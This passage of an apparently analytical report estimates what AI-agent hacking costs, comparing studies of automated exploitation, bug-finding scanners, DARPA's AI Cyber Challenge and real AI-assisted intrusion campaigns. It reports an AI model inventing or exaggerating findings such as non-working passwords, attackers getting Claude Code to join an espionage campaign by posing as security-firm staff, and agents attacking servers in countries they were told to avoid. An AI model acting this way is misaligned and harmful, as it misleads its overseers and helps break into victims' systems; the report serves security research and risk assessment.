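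So the description matters mainly because it raises the success rate. In CVE-Bench, the best result within five attempts was 25% of the flaws exploited with descriptions and 13% without. If each run costs the same either way, removing the description would nearly double the cost per exploit, a much smaller increase than in the one-day study. One likely reason is that an agent could succeed by achieving any of eight goals, such as reading a secret table or logging in as the administrator, through whatever flaw it found. AutoGPT did better without descriptions because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one in the CVE entry, which would suit an attacker just as well.

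The CVE description helps an agent exploit a flaw as well as find it. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the flaw in five of the fifteen one-day cases but exploited only one of them. A CVE entry may name the affected page or function, which is useful for both tasks.

A human would also need longer without the description. The agent-teams study's estimate for an expert working without one is $75. GPT-4 would have been cheaper than that only if at least four of its five runs on the one flaw had succeeded, because three successes would have cost $88 each.

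### A hundred known flaws in Linux

Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview do some of the selection. They gave it a list of 100 flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick the ones that looked exploitable. It picked 40 and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of those attempts succeeded, including the two exploits that cost under $1,000 and under $2,000. The cheaper one started from an automatic testing tool's report and took half a day, and the other took less than a day.

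The success rate was therefore above 50% for the flaws the model chose, but between 21% and 40% for the whole list. The higher rate applies to an attacker who wants any working Linux exploit, but not to one who needs an exploit for a particular flaw on the list. The cost of exploiting the sixty flaws the model set aside is unknown because it never tried them. Carlini and colleagues don't price the filtering step, which was probably cheap compared with writing an exploit. Because the model did the filtering, they could have included its cost using the provider's records.

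The two published prices are also for exploits that work only on certain machines. Both flaws had been patched for more than a year, and both exploits need a permission that most hardened machines disable. An attacker would have to find a machine that was badly out of date and had the permission switched on.

A model's training data may also include information about an old flaw that isn't in the prompt. In a few cases, Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs of the Linux flaws it was working on. Such information probably mattered less in the one-day study, where eleven of the fifteen flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. Given the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited nine of those eleven.

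### Fifty old websites

Fang and colleagues built a flaw into each of the fifteen sites in the February 2024 website study. They also tried GPT-4 on about fifty real websites. To choose these, they first excluded sites that were static or generated from secure templates, which a program can recognize automatically. Then they looked for older sites, which they thought were less likely to be maintained.

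GPT-4 found one flaw on one site. The flaw could have let an attacker plant a script in the site's pages, but the site recorded no personal information, so there was little to steal.

At the study's average of $4.19 a run, one run on each site would have cost about $209. Fang and colleagues don't report how many runs they made, but five per site, as in the laboratory, would have cost about $1,050. The estimate is also very imprecise because it rests on a single find. Assuming one run per site, that result is statistically consistent with a true cost per find anywhere from about $40 to $8,300.

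The success rate was about 43% per run in the laboratory and 2% per site in the field. Much of the difference may have nothing to do with the agent's skill, since many of the real sites may have had no flaw to find. An attacker would still pay for runs on those sites, which the published $9.81 leaves out because it is the price of hacking a website already known to be vulnerable. The $209 leaves out the work of filtering sites, and Fang and colleagues don't say how many they went through to get their fifty.

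### One site or a whole domain

Wiz, a cloud security company, worked with Irregular to measure what happens when an agent has to choose where to look. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, they built ten websites with flaws modeled on real incidents. A professional penetration tester, who breaks into systems to test their security, solved the challenges first to make sure they were fair. The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025 but are now well behind.

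When the researchers pointed an agent at one site at a time, it solved nine of the ten challenges. Including failed runs, each success cost under $1 for six of them and between $1 and $10 for the other three. When the researchers instead asked the agents to find flaws anywhere on the domain that hosted all the challenges, the agents solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between subdomains, tried superficial tests, and were less likely to pursue a promising lead.

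A real attacker would probably face a much larger increase. The domain was full of planted flaws, and the agent could confirm success on each by finding a hidden string of characters. The fifty real websites, which Fang and colleagues had already filtered, yielded one flaw. Wiz Research and Irregular warn that mass scanning needs a different cost calculation, and note that their figures exclude the cost of developing an agent and fitting it to a target.

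Narrow instructions can also misdirect an agent. While investigating a real break-in, the researchers gave an agent three web directories from a preliminary scan. It spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on them and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a broader scan and in about five minutes found an exposed administration page that still had its default password. This comparison slightly overstates the human's advantage, because the investigator had already watched the agent find nothing in the three directories.

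### The right file

When the source code is available, researchers can narrow the search by giving the agent the file that contains the flaw. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) did this for six flaws that Mythos Preview had found, or probably found, in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg. They didn't describe the flaws to the models. Each model made three attempts at each flaw.

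OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts. The attempts cost $60.87 in total, or $12.17 per success, but the five successes covered only two distinct flaws, so each flaw cost $30.44. The model labeled Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, at a cost of $88.08. Kimi K2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, failed every time, at a cost of $3.50.

These are the costs of rediscovering a known flaw, not of exploiting one. GPT-5.5 submitted 16 candidates, and David and Gervais knew which ones to look for. A searcher without the answers would have had to check them all. But the test may understate what the models could do. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes, and the identifier listed for Claude Opus 4.7 contains a May 2025 date, which suggests that the researchers used an older model. Kimi K2's failures are weak evidence of what it can do, because its attempts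 cost only about 19 cents each.

A hint doesn't always make a flaw cheaper to find. *Chai* (2026) describes a system for finding flaws in cryptographic software and includes a test on wolfSSL, a widely used library for secure connections. The library had two flaws in how it checks security certificates. The researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find a flaw of this kind using Claude Opus 4.8. It made ten runs with no hint, ten with the name of the file, and ten with a particular commit (a recorded change to the code).

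| Hint | Average cost of a run | Found the easier flaw | Found the subtler flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.15 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| File | $6.22 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Commit | $3.90 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Naming the file nearly tripled the cost of a run. Those runs took more than twice as long, perhaps because the agent kept searching after it had found the obvious candidates. The counts need some caution, since the researchers' discussion gives seven successes out of ten without a hint, but their table gives ten. The agent found the subtler flaw once in thirty runs, which cost about $123 in total. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, found neither flaw in thirty runs that cost about $97.

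*Chai* reports that its own system, which feeds the same certificates to many libraries and looks for cases where they disagree, surfaced the two wolfSSL flaws for $1.07 and $2.05. Like the $50 figure for the run that found the OpenBSD flaw, these prices depend on hindsight. The whole certificate search cost $52.50 and produced 147 disagreements, which someone then had to sort through.

### The dispute over small models

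In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit software flaws. Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could do a good deal of the same analysis. Fort founded AISLE, which uses AI to find and fix software flaws.

Fort isolated the function containing a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and gave it to eight models with some context, such as which values came from the network. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. They did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, where one model recovered the full reasoning and another recovered part of it.

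Critics objected that someone had already done the hard part by finding the function. A penetration tester makes this case in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, and notes that the OpenBSD prompt also contained a strong hint. The hint was to consider what happens when the numbers that track network data wrap around, which is central to the flaw. Fort had acknowledged the hints, said that the tests involved no tools, and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But Fort also argued that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search in much the same way. Anthropic's scaffold, for example, first has the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.

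Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing matters. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file or just the vulnerable function, running each model eight times for each of the two flaws. With whole files, the models reported the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs, and never with every detail correct. With the FreeBSD function alone, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the nature of the flaw in all 24 of their runs. The OpenBSD function was harder, and Gemini missed that flaw every time.

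Recognizing a flaw in a function is less impressive if the model also reports flaws in safe code. At a reader's suggestion, Fort ran six of the models on the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Anyone who used those models to scan thousands of functions would have many false alarms to check.

Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, drops the hand-picked functions and describes a simple scanner. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, searches the file for flaws, and reviews its own findings several times. Given the whole FreeBSD file, one small open model found the flaw in all three runs and correctly cleared the repaired version three times. Semgrep's stronger models had mostly failed with the same file, so the scanner's design probably made much of the difference. Fort tuned the prompts to memory errors in the language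 FreeBSD is written in.

Fort also ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. The FreeBSD scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and all the tests cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of findings from FreeBSD survived the automatic review, and Fort examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one bug, and the project's security team was still investigating another, about 26 years old. The $100 doesn't include the closer examination. If each finding took 30 to 60 minutes to check, as Yu reported for WordPress plugins, checking the top 30 to 40 would cost $750 to $2,000 at $50 an hour.

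Fort has therefore shown that cheap models can find some real flaws without a person choosing the function. This is a weaker result than matching Mythos Preview, because Fort doesn't report that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw and never had the small models build and run an exploit. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* goes further than the evidence, and the article itself notes that the replications didn't cast doubt on Mythos Preview's overall performance. Both companies also have a commercial interest in their results. AISLE benefits if the system around the model matters more than the model, and Semgrep remarks that its finding in favor of filtering code beforehand was not unwelcome.

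### When preselection is fair

Real attackers also choose easy targets and read advisories, the public notices that describe flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that known flaws cause a large fraction of real-world harm, since the patch shows an attacker where the flaw is and many systems are still unpatched. In the one-day study, Fang and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who has the flaw's description. For that attacker, $8.80 is a better estimate of the cost per exploit than $264.

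Preselecting targets is legitimate, then, as long as the cost figure includes the cost of selection and the human in the comparison gets the same information. The fifty websites illustrate the second condition. At the website study's estimate of 100 minutes per site, a human would need about $4,200 of time to check all fifty, while running the agent once on each would cost $209 in total. If both found one flaw, the agent would have found it for a twentieth of the cost. The low yield raises the cost per find for both, so it would be unfair to compare the agent's $209 with the $80 it costs a human to hack one site that is known to be vulnerable.

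Counting the cost of choosing a target can change the ratio considerably. Suppose an attacker has to spend $20 to find a system that still has a particular one-day flaw, whether an agent or a human then exploits it. The agent's total rises from $8.80 to $28.80 and the human's from $25 to $45. The agent still saves $16.20 per exploit, but the human's total is now 1.6 times the agent's, down from 2.8 times.

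The agent might also select targets for less money than a person would. Mythos Preview chose the forty Linux flaws itself, and Fort's scanner read each FreeBSD file for less than a third of a cent. If a person would need hours to do the same selection, counting that work would widen the agent's advantage. None of these studies timed a person doing it.

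## How much human work is left out?

Most published dollar figures leave out the human work around an agent's runs, from writing the scaffold to turning a demonstration into a usable attack. This work can add anywhere from less than a dollar to hundreds of dollars to the cost of each exploit, depending on how many exploits follow.

### Adding people to the formula

Adding the fixed and recurring human work to the model cost gives

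cost per success = fixed cost ÷ number of successes + human minutes per success × wage per minute + model cost per success

The last term is the C ÷ R from earlier. The human minutes have to include time spent on failed runs, just as C ÷ R includes the tokens those runs used.

Suppose an engineer spends 80 hours building an agent, at $60 an hour. That $4,800 adds very different amounts to the cost of an exploit depending on how many the agent produces:

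$4,800 ÷ 15 exploits = $320, and $4,800 ÷ 10,000 exploits = $0.48

If the model costs $8.80 per exploit, as in the one-day study, and no other human work is needed, an exploit would cost about $329 in the first case and $9.28 in the second. The model costs $16.20 less per exploit than the study's human expert, so the savings would cover the engineer's 80 hours after about 300 exploits.

### Writing the scaffold

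Judging by its size, the one-day agent probably took much less than 80 hours to write. It had 91 lines of code and a prompt of 1,056 tokens, or roughly 800 words. If Fang and colleagues spent a working day on it, the fixed cost was $400 at their own rate of $50 an hour. That adds about $31 for each of the thirteen flaws the agent exploited, which is more than the human expert's $25 per flaw. Spread over a thousand exploits, it would add $0.40 to each.

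The cost of writing even a short scaffold is negligible only if the attacker plans to use it hundreds of times or can write it in about an hour. The attacker also avoids this fixed cost if someone else has already built the agent. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview inside Claude Code, an existing product, with a one-paragraph prompt. They report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

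### Building a place to test

Setting up the target can take longer than writing the agent. The CVE-Bench researchers, for example, spent 5 to 24 person-hours on each flaw.

Sean Heelan, a security researcher, published experiments in January 2026 that depended on this kind of preparation. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he describes giving agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents had to exploit it in six scenarios with different defenses and goals. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in all but two.

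Heelan built the test environment and an automatic verifier, which checked whether an exploit had made QuickJS do something it normally can't, such as open a network connection. The agents could then search for hours without human help.

Most runs had a limit of 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. In the hardest scenario, the successful GPT-5.2 run took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan puts the true cost nearer $150 because four agents worked on the problem in parallel.

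Heelan doesn't report how many hours the preparation took. If it took 80 hours, as in the example above, it would add $120 to the cost of each of 40 exploits. But all the exploits use the same flaw, and an attacker might want only the hardest one, which would cost $4,950 with all the preparation included, instead of $150. Heelan has published the code, so anyone repeating the experiment can avoid much of the preparation cost. Another agent had found the flaw beforehand, and these figures exclude the cost of running it.

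### Discarded runs, and Mako's $4.61

Developers usually run an agent many times before the runs they report. Narisetty and Kore (2026), in *Mako*, give one of the lowest recent cost figures, and it probably does include these earlier runs. Mako is a web-hacking agent made by LaunchSafe, a security company. It broke into all 104 applications in a public set of practice targets, for a total model bill of $478.99:

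$478.99 ÷ 104 = $4.61

When Mako failed, its software diagnosed the problem, wrote or improved a tool, and tried again. About 50 of its roughly 180 tools were new or improved by the end of the campaign. Narisetty and Kore don't specify whether the bill covers the failed attempts, but their other figures strongly suggest it does.

The successful runs averaged 10.5 turns, each consisting of one request to the model and one tool call, for a total of about 1,090 turns. The campaign used an estimated 1.03 billion tokens. If the successful runs had used all of them, each turn would have taken about 940,000 tokens, or several novels' worth of text. Mako's prompt was surely far shorter, so most of the money must have been spent on other runs.

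The $4.61 therefore includes much of the model's share of the fixed cost, which most studies leave out. Attacking the same 104 applications again with the finished tools would probably cost much less. The cost for an unfamiliar website is harder to predict because some of the tools contain knowledge specific to the practice applications.

The figure includes no human time. About 42 of the applications wouldn't build or run on the researchers' computers until someone repaired the setup. If each repair took half an hour at $50 an hour, the repairs would cost $1,050 in total, or about $10 per application, more than twice the model cost. Narisetty and Kore describe a tool-building process that runs without manual intervention, but they don't claim that it wrote every tool on its own in one uninterrupted run.

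### Engineering in place of supervision

Leaving an agent unattended saves human time on each run, but someone first has to make the system reliable enough to leave alone. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency DARPA, shows how expensive that can be. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in open-source software, with no human help allowed. *SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that each team had up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for models.

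DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task. A team could succeed at a task by submitting a patch, an input that triggered a flaw, a correct judgment on a bug report, or a bundle linking several of these. None of these is an exploit as this report uses the term.

It is also unclear which costs the $152 includes. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* reports total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on models. The published scores imply roughly 400 to 700 successes across all the teams, depending on how many points each earned. That works out to $117 to $205 per success for models alone, or about $510 to $900 for all spending. So the $152 probably leaves out cloud computing, which was most of the cost. Alternatively, DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one malfunctioning system submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw.

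Neither total includes development costs. DARPA (2024) awarded each finalist $2 million after the semifinal, and Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, describes this as money for a year of refining the systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each also gave every team $50,000 in model credits for development, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The awards and credits total about $15 million. The seven systems would need about 100,000 successes between them to bring that down to $152 per success.

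Prize money is only a rough guide to what the teams spent. They built systems to patch flaws as well as find them, and an attacker doesn't need the patching. Because the finalists had to release their code, later users can avoid most of the development cost. AI can also do some of the engineering. The fourth-placed team had AI write more than 90% of its code.

Much of the engineering went into keeping the systems running. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. The second- and third-placed systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A person watching might have fixed that in minutes, but the rules didn't allow human intervention. An attacker can build a less reliable system and step in when it breaks, which lowers the fixed cost but adds human time to each successful exploit.

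### Checking the output

Even a few minutes of checking per run can cost more than the model. If Fang and colleagues spent five minutes judging each run of the one-day agent, they spent 12.5 minutes per success, because only 40% of runs succeeded. At $50 an hour, that is about $10 per success, compared with $8.80 for the model.

Zhang and colleagues report how long they spent checking patches. In a separate experiment, they had Claude Code try to patch the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted for the final. The model cost $119.53, and checking its patches took one person-week. Of the 53 patches that passed the automatic tests, 20 turned out to be wrong. Assuming a 40-hour week at $50 an hour, each correct patch cost

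$119.53 ÷ 33 = $3.62 for the model alone, and $2,119.53 ÷ 33 = $64.23 with the checking

A working exploit is usually easier to recognize than a correct patch. Carlini and colleagues spent several days verifying and writing up two of Mythos Preview's Linux exploits, but they needed much of that time to understand and explain them. They were already very confident that the exploits worked, because running them gave full control of the machine. A criminal could use the exploits at that point without understanding or explaining them.

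Anthropic hired security contractors to validate every report of a flaw found by Mythos Preview before sending it to the software's maintainers. In 198 reviewed reports, the contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues say they may eventually have to relax the requirement for human review because thousands of findings are still waiting.

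The contractors' hours and fees are not given. Yu reported 30 to 60 minutes per flaw for WordPress plugins. At that rate, reviewing 198 reports would cost about $5,000 to $10,000, though flaws in operating systems and browsers may well take longer.

### From a demonstration to a usable attack

An exploit that works once in a laboratory may need more work before it is useful. Mythos Preview wrote the first version of several browser exploits by itself, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make them more severe. One of the resulting exploits would let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Carlini and colleagues don't say how long this joint work took.

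The amount of human work left out depends on the target. Mythos Preview needed no human help after the initial request to produce a FreeBSD exploit that gave full control of a server. Heelan's exploits targeted QuickJS, which has at most a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so they don't show how much help an agent would need with a major browser.

Heelan also distinguishes between writing an exploit and operating inside a victim's network. An agent can fail thousands of times on a private copy of a program and lose only tokens, but one mistake on a live network can end the operation, so an attacker has more reason to keep a person involved there.

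### What operators still do

Investigators' reports on real attacks give some idea of how much work people still do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

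In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. At $50 an hour, the operator's time across both examples would cost about $6 to $25.

But most of the attacks failed, and the operators presumably spent time on those too. If they spent ten minutes on each of 30 organizations and broke into five, each success took an hour of human time, or $50. They also had to build the attack framework, choose the targets and persuade Claude to take part, which they did by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. And they had to check Claude's claims, because it sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, such as passwords that didn't work.

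A much larger campaign in 2026 targeted PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, traced it to a likely Russian-speaking operator who used OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The operator started with an empty workspace on August 31, four days after PaperCut disclosed the flaws, and broke into the first real server just under four hours later. By the afternoon of September 2, the operator had broken into at least 440 servers.

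GreyNoise doesn't report the operator's hours, but its timeline runs 49 hours from the first download to the last new break-in. If one person had worked all 49 hours, their time would have cost $2,450 at $50 an hour. The table divides that cost by the number of victims at each stage.

| Stage reached | Victims | Operator's time per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the server | 440 | $5.57 |
| Collected passwords or other credentials | 280 | $8.75 |
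| Extracted secrets from the operating system or network | 147 | $16.67 |
| Gained administrator control of the whole Windows network | 12 | $204 |

One person probably worked far fewer than 49 hours, but there may have been several people, and some of the preparation was done in earlier campaigns. Whatever the true total, the human time per network takeover was about 37 times the human time per break-in, because there were about 37 times as many break-ins.

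The operator also did work that laboratory studies leave out of their cost figures. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which is based on files left exposed on the operator's server, describes merging target lists, filtering them by country and removing systems that weren't running PaperCut. The files record the user interrupting a long scan, after which the project added a quicker first check. Later, 291 failed attacks were sorted by cause so that the next round could address each problem separately. AI was involved throughout, but the files don't show which decisions a person made. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI greatly reduced the effort of keeping the campaign going, but that the evidence doesn't amount to fully autonomous exploitation.

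Supervision was far from complete. The operator had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, yet GreyNoise's list of victims includes 20 servers in those countries. If an operator wants to avoid attention from particular governments, the harm from mistakes like these could far outweigh the few minutes saved by not checking.

Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker had a DeepSeek agent look for targets and launch attacks on its own. The attacker also exploited systems manually, and only the manual attacks had confirmed impact.

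### What a criminal can skip, and what they must add

A criminal doesn't need to repair old practice applications, test an agent five times on a flaw it has already exploited, or write a report that a maintainer will trust. Adding the cost of all of a research team's hours to the $8.80 would therefore overstate an attacker's cost.

Some laboratory work is useful to criminals too. The PaperCut operator built a private copy of the vulnerable server and a small Windows network with eight fake users, and tested the attack there before using it on a victim. This took a few hours at most because the agents did much of the work, and the operator could spread the effort over hundreds of break-ins.

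Unlike researchers, criminals also have to find victims, avoid detection, cope with differently configured systems, and profit from the access they gain. This work recurs with each victim, so it doesn't shrink as the number of exploits grows, and cheaper tokens reduce it only if agents can take it over. In the PaperCut campaign, an agent sometimes needed only minutes to go from a break-in to control of the whole network. With other victims, days passed before the next step, a delay GreyNoise attributes entirely to the operator not having acted.

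## What do the model and tools cost an attacker?

The model bill is the easiest cost to measure, but a published figure may not match what an attacker would pay. The same model can cost more than ten times as much per success in one scaffold as in another, and attackers don't always pay list price.

### How a model bill adds up

Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads, because the model has to generate output one token at a time, as Bai, Huang and colleagues explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). Output tokens include reasoning tokens, which the model writes to work through a problem before it acts. Cached tokens, which are input the provider processed and kept from an earlier request, cost the least.

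Caching matters for agents because the scaffold must resend the whole history to the model on every turn, along with the newest result. *TurnCost* (2026) points out that the customer pays for an early token again on every later turn, so the cost grows faster than the number of turns.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, every later turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and the model writes 200 tokens a turn. The table uses the Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). The rates per million tokens are $3 for ordinary input, $3.75 for new text that the provider caches for reuse, $0.30 for cached text and $15 for output.

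| Turns | Tokens read | New text | Cached text | Output | Total | Total without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $0.41 | $0.85 | $0.15 | $1.41 | $9.00 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $0.78 | $3.21 | $0.30 | $4.29 | $33.00 |

Doubling the number of turns triples the bill, and output is only about a tenth of it or less.

Records of real use look similar. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 350,000 model requests from 43 software developers. Cached history made up 59.5% of the cost at list price, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. The median request had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. These developers were writing software rather than attacking it, but the web-hacking agent Mako had the same pattern. Narisetty and Kore estimate that about 95% of its tokens were input, because it sent its memory and roughly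 180 tool descriptions on every turn and wrote about 100 tokens in reply.

A study that charges all input at the full rate can therefore overstate the bill. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80%, depending on the provider. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), 99.3% of a Claude agent's input came from the cache, which cut the bill by 88.6%. At the full rate, these bills would have been 1.7 to 9 times as high.

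For the same reason, a model's headline price is a poor guide to what a run will cost. Anthropic charges the same rates for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but a million tokens of cached text cost $1.00 with Fable 5 and $0.25 with Fable 5.1. The 50-turn run above would cost $4.69 with Fable 5 and $2.56 with Fable 5.1.

Switching to a cheaper model partway through a run may not save money, because the new model has to read the whole history at the full, uncached rate. Claude Opus 4.8 can reread 100,000 cached tokens for $0.05. Claude Haiku 4.5's list price is a fifth of Opus 4.8's, but reading those tokens for the first time would cost $0.10.

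Providers also keep cached text only for a limited time. In the *TraceLab* records, 97.5% of input came from the cache when the agent continued on its own after using a tool, but only 84.4% when it had been waiting for a person. An operator who pauses an agent to check its work may therefore pay more for the model and also spend their own time.

### One model, three scaffolds

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the scaffold matters. The researchers gave four agents the same ten tasks, each based on a real flaw in open-source software. Each agent received the source code and the program's entry point, but no description of the flaw, and had two hours to produce an input that crashed the program. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and one of those three was the simple agent published with the Cybench puzzles.

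| Scaffold | Model | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $8.58 | 10 of 10 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $21.06 | 5 of 10 | $4.21 |
| Cybench agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $49.34 | 5 of 10 | $9.87 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | $21.43 | 8 of 10 | $2.68 |

With the same model and tasks, each success cost more than eleven times as much with the Cybench agent as with OpenCode, mostly because the Cybench agent's total bill was higher. Even if it had succeeded on all ten tasks, each success would have cost $4.93.

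Lu and Chen suspect that how the scaffolds shorten their history is partly to blame. EnIGMA and the Cybench agent cut some of it off. This can remove information that the agent then has to find again and prevent reuse of the cache, which works only as long as the start of the text stays the same. The study doesn't isolate this cause from the other differences between the scaffolds.

Add-ons meant to save money had mixed effects. An add-on that shows the agent which parts of the program its test inputs reached cut the Cybench agent's cost per success to $2.54, but one that maps the connections within the code raised EnIGMA's to $29.11. Across all combinations that used DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most expensive success cost 34 times as much as the cheapest.

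Each combination ran only once per task, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems, and the most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Variation that large could shift the figures for ten tasks, but it probably wouldn't explain an elevenfold gap.

Cost also depends on the tasks. On a second set of twenty tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $132.65, or $6.63 a run, three times its cost on the first set. It succeeded on 17, at $7.80 per success. OpenCode, now using the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on all twenty for $4.38, or $0.22 each. Because both the model and the scaffold differ, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each.

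DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenCode can crash a program for $0.86 on those ten tasks, but that price doesn't cover a full exploit. Quoting the figure without naming OpenCode and the tasks would therefore be a misleading summary of this study.

### What studies price at zero

An agent also needs a machine to run on, and an attacker may need servers to attack from, storage for stolen data, commercial security tools or paid databases. Studies usually count few or none of these costs.

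| Study | What the dollar figure counts | What it leaves out or prices at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | Model tokens, web searches and paid records of who has owned a domain | Computing infrastructure, log-search software, storage, analysts' time |
| Lu and Chen | Tokens for the main model and any helper models | The server that checks for crashes, the computing needed to map the code, spending during development |
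| Narisetty and Kore | Model tokens at list price | The computers that ran the agent and its 104 targets |

The machine that runs the agent often costs too little to matter. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour, on top of tokens, to run an agent on its Managed Agents service. The Cybench agent took about 13.5 hours over its ten tasks, so at that rate the machine would add about $1.08 to the $49.34.

But some systems do far more computing outside the model. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, models accounted for less than a quarter of the spending.

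Paid data can add to an attacker's costs. In a separate test, Kassianik and colleagues had agents investigate a recorded break-in and priced the outside services the agents used. A web search cost half a cent, but a domain's ownership history cost $1.29, more than three times the $0.39 it cost to solve a Cybench puzzle with GPT-5.5. An attacker who researches victims this way could spend more on data than on the model.

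### Discounts and subscriptions

How much an attacker pays relative to list price depends on how they get access to a model. What they pay is the private cost of the attack, as distinct from its resource cost, which is the value of the chips, electricity and labor it uses up, whoever pays for them.

Ordinary discounts lower the private cost. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing of requests that can wait. This works well for a first pass over thousands of files, where no request depends on the answer to another, but poorly for an agent's main loop, where each turn has to wait for the last.

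Flat-rate subscriptions also lower what heavy users pay per exploit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but Anthropic also includes it in monthly plans. If a hypothetical user on a $200 plan used $1,000 worth of tokens at list price, an exploit that costs $8.80 at list price would cost them $1.76. The real saving depends on the plan's usage limits. The provider bears the cost of any resources that the fee doesn't cover.

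Bai and colleagues argue that agents undermine subscription pricing. A subscription works when typical customers use a predictable, limited number of tokens, but an agent can use a great many on a simple problem. Providers may respond by tightening their limits, so an attacker can't count on the discount lasting.

### Running a model on one's own hardware

An attacker can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it without paying per token. They pay for the hardware instead, even when it is idle. This can cost them more or less than paying per token, depending mostly on how much of the time the hardware is in use.

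Lu and Chen's twenty OpenCode runs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took about seven hours in total, so the model cost about $0.62 per hour of agent time. An attacker who rented a server for $20 an hour to run a similar model at the same speed would have to keep about 32 agents busy at all times to match the $0.62 rate. With only ten agents, each hour of agent time would cost $2, more than three times as much.

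Caching also lets a company's own server handle more work in the same time, although the owner gets no discount for cached input. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* covers one such server, running the open-weight model GLM, where 86.4% of the input came from the cache.

Self-hosting therefore makes financial sense for large, steady campaigns but not for a few exploits. An attacker might still choose it for privacy, or because no provider can cut them off.

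### Stolen access

Stolen access lowers an attacker's costs and leaves someone else to pay for the usage. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers without authorization. During its investigation, the company recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, in a campaign against exposed AI systems. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a news report on the same campaign, puts the marketplace's prices at 40% to 60% below the official ones.

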